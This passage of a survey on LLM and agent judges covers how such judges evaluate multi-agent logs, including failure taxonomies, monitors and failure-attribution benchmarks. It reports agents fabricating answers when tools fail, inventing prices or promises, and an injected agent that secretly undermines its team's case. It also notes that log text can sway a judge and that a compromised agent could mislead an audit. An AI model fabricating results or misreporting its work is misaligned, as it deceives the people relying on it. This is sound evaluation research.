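The examples helped considerably, but even with them the judge missed nearly a quarter of the failures that the experts had found. The accuracy score obscures these misses because, judging from the figures, the experts marked a mode as present in only about 16% of cases (each case is one mode in one log). A judge that never flagged anything would therefore be about 84% accurate.

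They also imply that o1 wrongly flagged about 3% of the cases in which a mode was absent. Because the judge checks every log for 14 modes, it would flag at least one mode in about a third of logs that contained no failure, if its errors were independent. This estimate is rough, since the test set can't have been larger than the 21 logs the experts labelled across all their agreement studies. Still, a developer who raised an alarm whenever the judge flagged any mode could expect many false alarms.

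Some flags in successful runs are probably correct, because a system can make mistakes and still finish the job. Cemri and colleagues had o1 label runs without giving it the outcome. It flagged a disobeyed task specification in 33% of the successful runs of MetaGPT, a programming system, and in 17% of the failed ones. Two other failure modes, withholding information and not knowing when to stop, appeared only in failed runs of the two systems they compared. The groups were small, but the results suggest that an alarm rule should treat some failure modes as more serious than others.

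The dataset has since grown from about 200 logs to 1,642 and covers seven multi-agent systems. That was too many for people to label at 15,000 lines per log, so o1 labelled them, at an average cost of $1.80 each. Testing a new judge against these labels therefore partly measures how closely its labels match o1's.

Agreement figures are hard to compare across studies. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs and found exact agreement on the primary label, the main reason for each failure, in 87.5% of cases. It compares this figure with o1's 94% accuracy, but the 94% includes credit for every mode that o1 correctly left unflagged. Matching the primary label is arguably harder. The paper also left out successful runs, so it offers no evidence about false alarms.

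Some categories are hard even for people to apply. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 cases of multi-agent failure. They agreed well on the type of step at which the failure arose (kappa 0.81) but poorly on whether the agents had repeated themselves or stalled (kappa 0.37), so the researchers added an explicit decision rule for that category. A similar rule would help at the refund desk, where a second policy lookup could be a sensible precaution or a sign that the planner is repeating steps without making progress.

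*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) took a stricter approach. Two panels of three people labelled 182 failed agent runs with 18 categories, and the panels' overall kappa was 0.66. Only 12 categories reached 0.5 individually, so the judge uses only those. It may choose up to three per run and must cite evidence for each. Dropping the other six makes sense for measurement, because a judge can't be checked on a label that people can't agree about. But those failures still occur, and an "other" category would let the judge report them.

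### A food-ordering agent with three categories

The judge in the food-ordering study by Zhang and colleagues had far fewer categories than MAST. It passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate alarm determined whether the conversation counted as a failure. The agent took orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The test conversations came from a scenario generator, and most had five to nine customer turns.

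Human reviewers read the conversations and tool calls in full. In one batch, they found nine patterns (faults that recurred across conversations), of which the automated system had captured two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 separate defects, none of which the alarm had flagged. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for recall is 6% to 55% for the patterns and 0% to 14% for the defects.

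The two results are not independent either, because the smaller batch, judging by the numbering, is the first 31 conversations of the larger one. The alarm did not fire on any of the 100 conversations, so the two captured patterns presumably came from the judge's scores, which a separate log recorded.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is that the judge concentrated on single turns. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in her cart, mentions that she has just realised she is allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the items already in the cart for dairy before confirming. A judge that looks only at the tone of the last reply will not notice if the agent skips this check.

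Their table rates how often the judge caught each kind of defect:

| Defect | Context needed to recognise it | Does the judge catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up statistic | One turn | Medium |
| A reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| An invented price or total | One turn, plus the contents of the cart | Low |
| An item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
| An order placed without a clear confirmation, or a clear confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
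| A request for human help that stays active after the customer says "never mind" | Whole conversation | Almost never |
| "Confirm my order" after a digression, when the agent has lost track of the order | Whole conversation | Almost never |

Recall falls as the judge needs more context. The table supports this general pattern but doesn't show how steep the decline is, because it gives the researchers' broad ratings of example defects, not measured rates.

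Missing categories were another cause. Of 30 patterns that reviewers confirmed across several batches, 15 concerned the state of the order, guardrails, safety or recovery from a problem, and the rubric had no category for any of these. The judge often noted such faults anyway. In a set of 220 conversations, it added 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice", so a manager looking at the scores would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

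The third cause was outside the judge. The judge's scores and notes were not connected to the alarm, which fired only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or failed a fixed check, so none of the 125 notes set it off. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the alarm fired 121 times, always because the agent had not responded.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the categories and the alarm caused most of the misses, because the judge had often written down the fault. That is plausible, but they did not check how many of the judge's notes were right. The judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations. When two people independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. Together they flagged 16 different conversations, or 20%. The samples may differ, and both people probably missed some defects, but many of the judge's notes could still be false alarms. The current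 alarm does not respond to quality, but an alarm triggered directly by the notes might go off on half of all orders.

The study covers one company and one brand, and does not name the judge model. The scenario generator produced an unusually large share of conversations with faults that span several turns, so recall on conversations with ordinary customers would probably be higher. The 23 defects rest on one analyst's review. The finding about how the categories and the alarm were set up is more solid, because it comes from the system's code and logs, not from anyone's labels.

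### What better wording can repair

A badly worded definition can make a capable model look like a poor judge. Beesetty asked native speakers of eleven languages to review the maths solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93), but barely agreed with it on whether the model that wrote the solution had noticed a detail and then dropped it (kappa 0.09). On that second question, another group of speakers had a kappa of 0.66 with the first group but only 0.15 with the judge. Beesetty then gave the judge the human reviewers' instructions, which had a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. Its kappa with the second group rose to 0.64, nearly matching the agreement between the two human groups.

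Better-chosen categories help too. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list such as MAST can't include failures specific to one system's roles or subject matter. Their method uses language models to draw up categories from a system's own logs. They tested it on 117 agent logs annotated by four experts, using the same panel of LLM judges and the same prompts for both sets of categories. The judges' agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure rose from a kappa of 0.52 with the original 20 categories to 0.68 with the new ones. Among lists for six domains, two lists shared on average only 14% of the categories that appeared in either.

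Before anyone uses a new list of categories, four language models must apply it consistently to logs they have not seen. The researchers note that this consistency does not make the categories correct. For example, all four models could agree that every second policy lookup is a failure, and the shop would then get useless alerts.

A good rubric also can't correct a mistake in the material the judge relies on. Part of the disagreement Beesetty reported came from two maths problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations omitted an essential clause. The models solved the problems as translated, but the reference answers were for the originals, and the judge attributed the mismatch to faulty reasoning by the models. At the refund desk, a judge given last year's policy would likewise fault a policy checker that had correctly followed this year's.

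A clear criterion also doesn't ensure that the judge will apply it; Mohammadi's step judge passed most of the invented promises. Zhang and colleagues predict that new categories would let the food-ordering agent's judge correctly label the faults it already notices, but would do little for faults that require comparing several turns. For those, they suggest giving the judge a record of how the cart and other parts of the order changed from turn to turn. They have not tested either change. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be software that shows the price paid and the amount refunded side by side, with their currencies, before the judge starts reading.

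## What an agent judge adds: tools, memory and further checks

Software can line up evidence for a judge only if a developer knew in advance what to compare. An agent judge can discover during the review that it needs something else, and fetch it. It works in a loop:

1. Choose a criterion, such as "no duplicate refunds".
2. Plan a check that would show whether the run meets it.
3. Fetch the evidence, from the log or from outside it.
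4. Record the result.
5. Give a verdict, or go back and look further.

You and colleagues write the loop as

*aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)*

Here sₜ is the judge's notes so far. The policy π uses them to pick the next check, aₜ, which returns an observation, oₜ, and u adds that observation to the notes. The judge stops after T checks, and g turns the notes into the verdict ŷ. Asking an LLM judge three times and taking a majority vote does not make it an agent judge by this definition, because the judge neither gathers new evidence nor examines the reasoning behind its other answers.

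### A refund that took 31 seconds

Suppose a customer of the refund desk returns a broken kettle that cost 45.00, on order 4502. The payment agent calls `issue_refund` once. The bank pays, but its confirmation gets lost, and the refund tool tries again on its own before it reports back. The log shows one call, with the status "ok" and 45.00 sent. An LLM judge looking for duplicate refunds would find no second call and would probably pass the run. An agent judge could go further:

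| Check | What the judge does | What comes back | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the spans and counts the refund calls | One `issue_refund` call, ok, 31 s | One call, but others take about a second |
| 2 | Opens that span in full | "Sent 45.00", no mention of a retry | The log does not explain the delay |
| 3 | Searches the bank's records for order 4502 | Two payments of 45.00, 30 seconds apart | The customer received 90.00 |
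| 4 | Searches for a reversal | None | Duplicate refund, evidence from checks 1 and 3 |

The agent judge searched the bank's records because the first check had shown an odd duration. If the records had shown a single payment, the judge would have passed the run. An LLM judge could only flag every slow refund, including the harmless ones, or let them all through.

The first two checks need only the log. MLflow is a tool that records and evaluates AI applications, and its documentation page *Agent-based Scorer (aka. Agent-as-a-Judge)* describes an agent judge that can do both checks. The judge's `ListSpans` tool lists the operations in a run, `GetSpan` fetches one of them in detail, and `GetTraceInfo` returns the run's timing and status. With these tools alone, the judge could not have gone beyond the second check, because it would also have needed access to the bank's records.

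### The first agent judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) introduced the idea of having one agent system evaluate the work of others. The paper also introduced DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks that each involve building a small AI application. The tasks have 365 requirements in total, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, a program has to load its data before it can plot the results.

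Three open-source coding systems running on GPT-4o attempted every task, and three experts judged which requirements each system had met. The experts spent 58 hours judging separately and another 28.5 hours debating to reach a consensus.

The agent judge started with eight modules. One mapped the project's files, another located the file that a requirement referred to, and a third read it. Others searched the code, retrieved passages from the log, stored earlier verdicts and planned the next step. The last module used a language model to judge whether the project met the requirement.

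The version of the judge that worked best had no search, memory or planning. The plans were unstable, and one wrong verdict in memory could lead to more wrong verdicts. Search added little because the projects had only a few hundred lines of code. Giving the model the right file did help. On OpenHands, a coding system, the judge's agreement with the experts was 65% when it had only the questioning module. Agreement rose to 76% when the file map was added, 82% when the judge could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant one.

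The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts' consensus, first with the project files alone and then with the log as well:

| Coding system | Requirements met | LLM judge | Agent judge | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22% | 84%, 69% | 89%, 92% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 45% | 65%, 72% | 84%, 87% | 85% |
| OpenHands | 43% | 60%, 71% | 90%, 90% | 86% |

MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge answering "not met" every time would have agreed with the experts on 78% of the requirements. The LLM judge agreed with them less often than that when it had the log. The agent judge did better than the LLM judge on all three systems. With the log, it also matched the consensus more often than the average expert did, even though the experts had helped to form it.

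The full evaluation cost $30.58 and took 118 minutes with the agent judge, compared with $29.63 and 11 minutes with the LLM judge. The costs were close because the LLM judge received a large amount of unselected material.

This test used finished software, where it is clear whether a file exists, and OpenHands worked as a single agent. The models of 2024 are also much weaker than those of late 2026, so an LLM judge might now do much better on the same tasks.

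### Workflows, searches, panels and memory

Later designs differ mainly in whether the developer plans the order of checks in advance (a fixed workflow) or the judge chooses each check as it goes (an adaptive search). CodeVisionary, one of the systems that You and colleagues describe, uses a fixed workflow to evaluate software by running it, analysing its code, inspecting its interface and consulting the web. Evaluation Agent, which assesses image generators, uses an adaptive search, choosing each test based on earlier results and stopping when it has enough evidence.

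A panel divides the work among several judges. In CollabEval, the judges first evaluate the case separately and then discuss it, and a final judge settles any remaining disagreement. At the refund desk, one judge could check the policy and another the payment. Panels and searches can be combined, and any of these judges can use tools.

An agent judge's memory usually lasts for a single review, and You et al. found few judges that keep lessons from one case to the next. One exception, FACT-AUDIT, stores cases with poor results and uses them to revise its later tests. A judge that reviews refunds could use persistent memory to learn that slow calls sometimes hide a second payment, and then check with the bank whenever it sees a slow call.

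In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues presented agent judges as a more robust successor to LLM judges. By November they had compared five agent judges with three ordinary reasoning models on three sets of paired answers, and found that the agent judges were not uniformly better. On one set, RM-Bench, an agent judge that can run code scored 83.7%, while the best ordinary model scored 73.9%. The other four agent judges scored between 50% and 67%, below all three ordinary models.

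These were small models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. The task was to pick the better of two answers, which often leaves a judge with nothing to look up. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about a case like the kettle, where the decisive evidence was in the bank's records.

*AutoJudge*, a 2026 method for multi-agent logs, uses another agent to design the checks. Given a log, a list of failure categories and a report format, this agent creates several specialised judges and one that combines their findings. For long logs, the judges can read a summary and open individual steps of the original. The method matched or beat fixed judges on several benchmarks. A developer could give it the refund rubric and get a set of judges without writing a prompt for each, but the judges might still miss failures that the rubric leaves out.

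### Freedom to revisit the evidence

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether tools help a judge. People recorded themselves doing computer tasks, such as making a logo in two drawing programs. Each task had a nearly identical version with one important requirement changed. Lù and colleagues created failures by pairing a recording of one version with the instruction for the other, so the work looked complete but got some detail wrong, such as a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle. The recordings resemble the logs of a single computer-use agent, not a team, and half of them have 121 steps or more.

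Some judges received the whole run in one request, while others worked as coding agents that could open any action or screenshot any number of times. The table compares the two approaches for five models on the 528 hardest cases, with the single-request result first. An invalid answer counts as an error.

| Judge | Failures caught | Sound runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.7% → 90.0% | 43.6% → 28.2% | 68.6% → 80.9% |
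| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% → 89.7% | 30.0% → 34.4% | 77.4% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.2% → 71.1% | 14.1% → 32.6% | 66.5% → 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 61.5% → 65.4% | 6.2% → 24.7% | 77.6% → 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1% → 31.9% | 37.0% → 38.3% | 60.1% → 46.8% |

Of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested both with and without tools, four did better with tools and four did worse. With tools, Qwen 3.6 27B caught slightly more failures but rejected four times as many sound runs. The researchers conclude that being able to revisit evidence "is not sufficient by itself". A judge also has to pick the right evidence and understand what it means for the request.

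The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Judges that received everything at once got shrunken screenshots, and for some models the researchers merged four screenshots into one image. Sharper images could therefore account for part of GPT-5.5's improvement. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% as an agent in Codex and 51.2% in OpenHands. All these models are behind the best of late 2026, which may use tools better.

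Unrequested side effects were the hardest kind of failure to identify. GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and named this category in only 24% of such cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 12%. Both may have rejected other cases under a different label. Opus accepted one run that posted a project update to the wrong channel, where all staff could read it. A judge at the refund desk could make the same mistake if it confirmed that the customer got her money but didn't check what else the agents had done.

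### One small question per span

GPT-5.5 opened about 12 images per run, so it left most of the screenshots unexamined. A fixed workflow can make sure a judge looks at everything. In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues tested such a workflow in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, using logs from *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of 148 logs in which people marked 841 errors. Some of the logs come from a multi-agent research system answering questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the rest from a single coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

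The workflow gives a language model one span at a time, with narrow questions such as whether the reasoning is sound or the tool call achieved its purpose. Separate checks cover an agent's work as a whole, such as whether the agent kept repeating itself.

In one GAIA log, an agent failed to find two figures in a video and made them up. Annotators had marked four problems in the log. The checks on individual spans found a malformed tool call and the invented answer. The checks on the whole agent also found the invented answer, along with the poor search and the wasted effort.

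Madvil and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both in this workflow and as an LLM judge that read the entire log in one pass:

| Logs | How GPT-5.4 read them | Flagged spans with a marked error | Flags with the right span and category | Logs too long to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, several agents | One pass | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| | Span by span | 82% | 62% | 0% |
| SWE-bench, one agent | One pass | 7% | 1% | 23% |
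| | Span by span | 86% | 64% | 0% |

The researchers, who work for the evaluation company Deepchecks, conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method, not the model's ability. The gap is large, but it has more to do with locating errors than with noticing them. GPT-5.4's score for identifying error categories, which combines precision and recall and ignores location, rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.70 on SWE-bench.

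Part of the difference in locating errors may come from copying identifiers. A judge that reads a whole log has to copy the faulty span's identifier from among many, while the workflow already has the identifier of the span it is checking.

The percentages in the table are also a form of precision, so they don't show how many of the 841 errors the judge missed. Some of *TRAIL*'s labels are inconsistent. In one log, an agent repeated the same malformed call, and the annotators marked the error sometimes on the model's span and sometimes on the tool's.

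When a judge checks every span and one failed span fails the whole run, as it does by default, false alarms add up, as with MAST's 14 failure modes. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of sound spans and its mistakes are independent, it would fail 63% of sound runs with 100 spans. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want future versions to weigh how serious an error is and whether it affected the outcome.

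### The system's own agents as auditors

The judging can also be divided among the agents that did the task. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) argue that each agent already knows its own role and its part of the job, while an outside judge has to understand all of them at once. In their protocol, a language model first lists every component that could be at fault, including tools and people. Each agent then writes a report on its own behaviour and that of the others, and casts a private vote. In a longer version, the agents also read one another's reports and question each other before voting.

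The researchers tested this on three sets of multi-agent runs. The first consists of 121 cases from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with natural errors, and each case has two to four agents. RehabTeam simulates a clinic that plans walking therapy for children, and TradingAgents is a team of twelve financial agents. Both contain injected faults. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right components, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model from September 2026, for the agents and the outside judge:

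| Runs | One outside judge | Agents vote independently | After reading all reports | After questioning each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 31% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| RehabTeam | 17% | 63% | 58% | 42% |
| TradingAgents | 54% | 85% | 36% | 67% |

Independent voting also beat the outside judge with two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, on all three sets. Letting the agents discuss the case before voting mostly made the results worse. The trading logs contain a harmless oddity, a data feed with financial results from after the simulated date. When the agents voted alone, they usually named the real culprit. After reading that many others had mentioned the analyst who used this feed, they added that analyst to their votes. Their votes often still included the real culprit, but the analyst now had at least as many.

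The advantage of any panel of judges depends on its members making different mistakes, and showing them each other's opinions too early can remove that advantage.

The comparison with the outside judge favors *POIROT*, which counts the votes, takes the number of faulty components from the answer key, and names that many. The outside judge could name too many components or none, and only an exact match counted as correct. Every run contained a failure, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. An agent controlled by an attacker would presumably write a misleading report about itself, and the researchers did not test this.

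### Moving the final check into code

Some checks don't need a language model. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what single agents do when a file, database or web service fails. They ran four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 30 tasks with nine types of injected fault, for 2,100 faulty runs. In 17.3% of them, the agent confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer. The worst cases involved truncated data. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750.

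Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor built on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an early version, the monitor simply decided whether the final answer was invented. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones. The researchers then moved most of this decision into code:

- If the answer is a total, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
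- If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool result, the code rejects the answer.
- If the answer contains nothing checkable, the agent has to restate it.
- Only then does the language model check whether the agent has answered a different question.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which may revise it once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a correct run. The language model also checks for problems during the run and can send corrections after an error appears.

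With the full monitor, the share of runs with correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share with fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the language model's final check, the shares were 54.7% and 13.4%. The result supports checking numbers with code but doesn't show how much the code contributed, because both versions included corrections during the run.

The monitor helped least on truncated data, which had the highest fabrication rate and where that rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncated data raises no error, so the monitor never stepped in during 224 of 324 runs. Checks done in code depend on the right evidence as much as a language model does. A total based on half the rows passes a recalculation from the same half, and the refund desk's currency error would also pass the second check, since "80.00" appears in a tool result.

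The study also shows how much a judge's reliability depends on the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 sorted 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as retrying in a loop or drifting from the task. They chose the same type for 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58. When they compared each run's final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91. The second task had both an answer key and fewer categories, so either could explain the higher agreement. A monitor of live refunds would have no answer key, though it could check part of the answer by looking up the payment.

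### What further checks cost

Extra checks can be expensive. In the computer-use study, GPT-5.5 read about 514,000 tokens and cost 40 cents per run, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost 66 cents. On the clinic and trading runs in *POIROT*, independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the outside judge, and the full discussion used up to 111 times as many. The expense may be acceptable when checking a clinic's treatment plan but not a kettle refund.

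Checks that depend on earlier results also have to run one after another. If the desk holds each payment until the judge has finished, the customer has to wait for all of them. Running the checks in parallel would save time, but the judge could no longer use one result to choose the next check.

A sequence of checks can also carry a mistake forward. You et al. point out that a faulty rubric or a badly extracted fact constrains every later judgement. If the refund judge looked up the wrong order at the bank, it would find no second payment and could cite that as convincing evidence for passing the run. If it kept the result in memory, the mistake might spread to other cases. The query is worth recording along with its result, so that a person or a second judge can repeat the check.

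Tools also add risk, because text in a log can influence the judge reading it, and an influenced judge with tools may do more damage than one that can only return a verdict. The refund judge needs to be able to read the bank's records, but not to move money.

Further checks help less when the judge and the agents tend to miss the same faults. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that evaluate other judges, lists shared biases among the field's remaining problems. In *POIROT*, the outside judge and every agent in a test ran on the same model. One injected fault in the trading team was an agent that appeared to argue for an investment while undermining the case for it. After a full discussion, the team identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs across the three models. The fault may be hard to spot, but asking twelve copies of a model is unlikely to help if that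 model tends to miss it.

Using a different model for the judge is a sensible precaution, though models with similar training can still make similar mistakes. Kaynar and colleagues used separate models for the agents, the monitor and the final grading, but all three came from Anthropic when the agent was Claude Haiku. Bank records and recalculated totals are a more independent check, provided the judge requests the right ones.

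You et al. suggest starting with a light check and using tools or people when the evidence is weak. That would keep costs down, but an LLM judge might not flag the evidence in the kettle's log as weak, because the log shows a single successful refund. A simple rule that flags any refund taking more than five seconds would send the log to the agent judge.

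## Naming the responsible agent and step

After an alarm, a developer has to decide what to repair. Most research on failure attribution uses the definition from the 2025 benchmark Who&When, in which a decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest one counts, and the agent that took it is the responsible agent.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, write this as

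*K(τ) = {t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds}, t⋆ = min K(τ), i⋆ = ρ(t⋆)*

Here τ is the failed run. R(τ, t) is an imagined rerun that keeps everything before step t, replaces the action at step t with the ideal one, and lets the agents continue. K(τ) is the set of steps t for which the rerun succeeds, t⋆ is the earliest of them, and ρ(t⋆) is the agent that acted at that step.

Treating the earliest decisive error as the responsible step is a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one run may contain several decisive errors, and that the step where the problem becomes visible may only be a consequence of an earlier step.

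### Where an error starts and where it becomes final

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, proposed a different target, the first step after which failure is inevitable:

*t† = min {t : every feasible continuation of the run after step t fails}*

We call this the point of no return. It can differ from the decisive error, as in this run of the refund desk. A lamp that cost 60.00 has arrived broken, and the policy allows a refund of 85%, or 51.00.

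| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks how much the shop can refund |
| 2 | Policy checker | Reads the policy but answers "60.00" |
| 3 | Planner | Should compare the answer with the policy, but approves 60.00 |
| 4 | Payment agent | Sends 60.00, as instructed |

The decisive error is step 2, because the customer would have received the right amount if the policy checker had answered "51.00". But the planner was supposed to check that answer and could still have caught the mistake. The payment agent cannot see the policy, so the point of no return is step 3. Chen and colleagues would blame the planner, because they hold a verifier responsible for missing an error it was supposed to catch.

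Both answers are useful, because a developer might fix either how the policy checker reads percentages or the planner's check. But a judge that names step 2 would score zero on this run if the benchmark's label were step 3.

The point of no return cannot come before a decisive error, provided the agent could have corrected that error. If correcting step t would have saved the run, success was still possible just before step t. Step accuracy scores from benchmarks with different definitions therefore measure slightly different skills.

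### Three ways to search a log

The simplest procedure is to give the judge the whole log at once and ask it to name the responsible agent and step. The judge can compare any two lines, but it may overlook the evidence in a long log. It also has to name an agent even if it finds no obvious mistake, in which case the prompt that Xia and colleagues use tells it to "decide one single agent in your mind".

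In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the log from the beginning, checks each step for an error, and stops at the first step it flags. A false alarm can therefore end the search too early. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it has a 38% chance of reaching step 20 when the first 19 steps are sound.

A step-by-step judge also can't use evidence from later steps. In the broken-headphones log, the planner leaves out the currency in line 5, but "Refund 80.00" looks fine until line 6 shows that the payment tool works in US dollars. The judge would probably pass line 5 and blame the payment agent.

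In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then reads only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. A log of 30 steps takes about five decisions, and the judge can't revise any of them. If each decision were right 90% of the time, the judge would find the right step in 59% of runs.

Binary search works badly when the evidence of an error is split between the two halves of the log. In the headphones log, the price is in line 2 and the payment is in line 6. The judge can see both when it first chooses a half, but after that it sees only the half it chose. If it picks lines 1 to 4, it sees a correct price and a correct reading of the policy. If it picks lines 5 to 7, it sees a request to refund 80.00 and a payment of 80.00. Neither half looks wrong on its own, so the judge has to guess from there on.

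### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, each run labelled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. In 126 of the runs, software assembled the team of agents automatically, and these logs average 8.6 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and average 50 steps. In the original study, which used GPT-4o as the main judge, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. In a log of 8.6 steps, a random guess would find the right step about 12% of the time.

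These scores are out of date, since GPT-4o was released in 2024. The labels also have a weakness that a better judge can't overcome, because Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers using such logs could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the inputs, the agents' instructions and a description of the system. It has 220 failed runs, 176 from two multi-agent systems and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules they treat as separate components. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the responsible agent and step, with and without the correct answer to the task (or, for coding, the test results).

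| Procedure | With the answer: agent, step | Without it: agent, step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62%, 28% | 58%, 23% |
| Step by step | 61%, 17% | 54%, 13% |
| Binary search | 39%, 13% | 37%, 9% |
| Agent judge that opens steps as needed | 66%, 30% | 59%, 26% |
| Agent judge that also reruns steps | 67%, 33% | 61%, 28% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the agent judge's accuracy at identifying the responsible step fell from 30% to 17%, and its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. A judge often needs an agent's inputs to find the responsible step, because without them it cannot distinguish an agent that ignored a warning from one that never received it.

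The judge's accuracy also depended on where in the run the responsible step fell. In Magentic-One, it found 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of that system's failures begin early, with a bad plan, which is where the judge was least accurate.

The judge that reran steps proposed up to three candidate steps, altered the input at each one and watched the next three steps without running the task to the end. Chen and colleagues found that many failures came from the design of the system, so even a good correction often could not save the run. Their test shows whether a correction improves the agents' behaviour for a few steps, but not whether the blamed step was decisive. This judge scored three percentage points higher than the ordinary agent judge, a difference of about seven runs.

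Xia and colleagues tried to improve the judge itself. In their method, AgentLocate, a judge names an agent and a step, and three evaluators running on the same model then criticise its answer and vote. The researchers fine-tune the judge on the outcome, so that afterwards it can work alone. They tested it on part of Who&When without giving it the correct answers to the tasks. Here are the results for two of their four models, with the whole log read at once:

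| Judge | Logs | Plain judge: agent, step | AgentLocate: agent, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Automatic teams | 52%, 12% | 62%, 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Automatic teams | 31%, 19% | 69%, 38% |
| GPT-4o | Magentic-One | 58%, 8% | 54%, 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Magentic-One | 46%, 4% | 63%, 17% |

The improvement is substantial, but the test sets are small, with about 42 runs for the automatic teams and 24 for Magentic-One, judging from the scores. Qwen's step accuracy on the automatic teams was 17% with one evaluator, 38% with three, 21% with five and 36% with seven. Much of this variation is probably noise, since there is no clear reason for accuracy to fall with five evaluators and recover with seven. On Magentic-One logs longer than about 5,200 tokens, the fine-tuned Qwen judge never found the right step.

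Xia and colleagues also found that the agents judges got wrong most often tended to be those that verify or retrieve information. They suggest that judges mistake the place where an error surfaces for the place where it began, which fits the results for Magentic-One's early failures. But these agents are also among those most often at fault, so they would appear often in a list of mistakes anyway.

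Results from different groups don't always agree. *AgenTracer* presents a judge with eight billion parameters, trained on failures that its developers created by rerunning and altering other runs. The paper reports that this judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18%. When Xia and colleagues applied the method to their four models, step accuracy never rose above 13%. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce it and three other methods, but could not match the published figures.

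All of these judges are well behind the frontier of late 2026. But the newer models that Zhu and Pu tested also missed the decisive step in most real failed runs, and no one has published comparable results for the strongest current models.

### An audit of the benchmarks

A judge could also score well for the wrong reason. In October 2026, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked whether high scores show that a judge has checked the faulty step against the rest of the run. Their worry was that the benchmarks contain giveaways, or cues, that reveal the labelled step without any such check. They proposed four tests:

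| Test | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Can a simple program find the label from part of the log? | Show it one step at a time, or only the positions of the steps |
| Cue following | Does the judge depend on the cue? | Move or reword the cue, leave the error alone and compare the answers |
| Residual accuracy | Does the judge find errors that the cue does not reveal? | Score it on the runs that the simple program gets wrong |
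| Aggregation | Does the ranking depend on how the benchmark was put together? | Change the mix of failures or the scoring measure |

*Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and injecting an error there. Xu and Gao focused on 311 runs of ALFAgent, a single agent that plays text games about household chores. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error.

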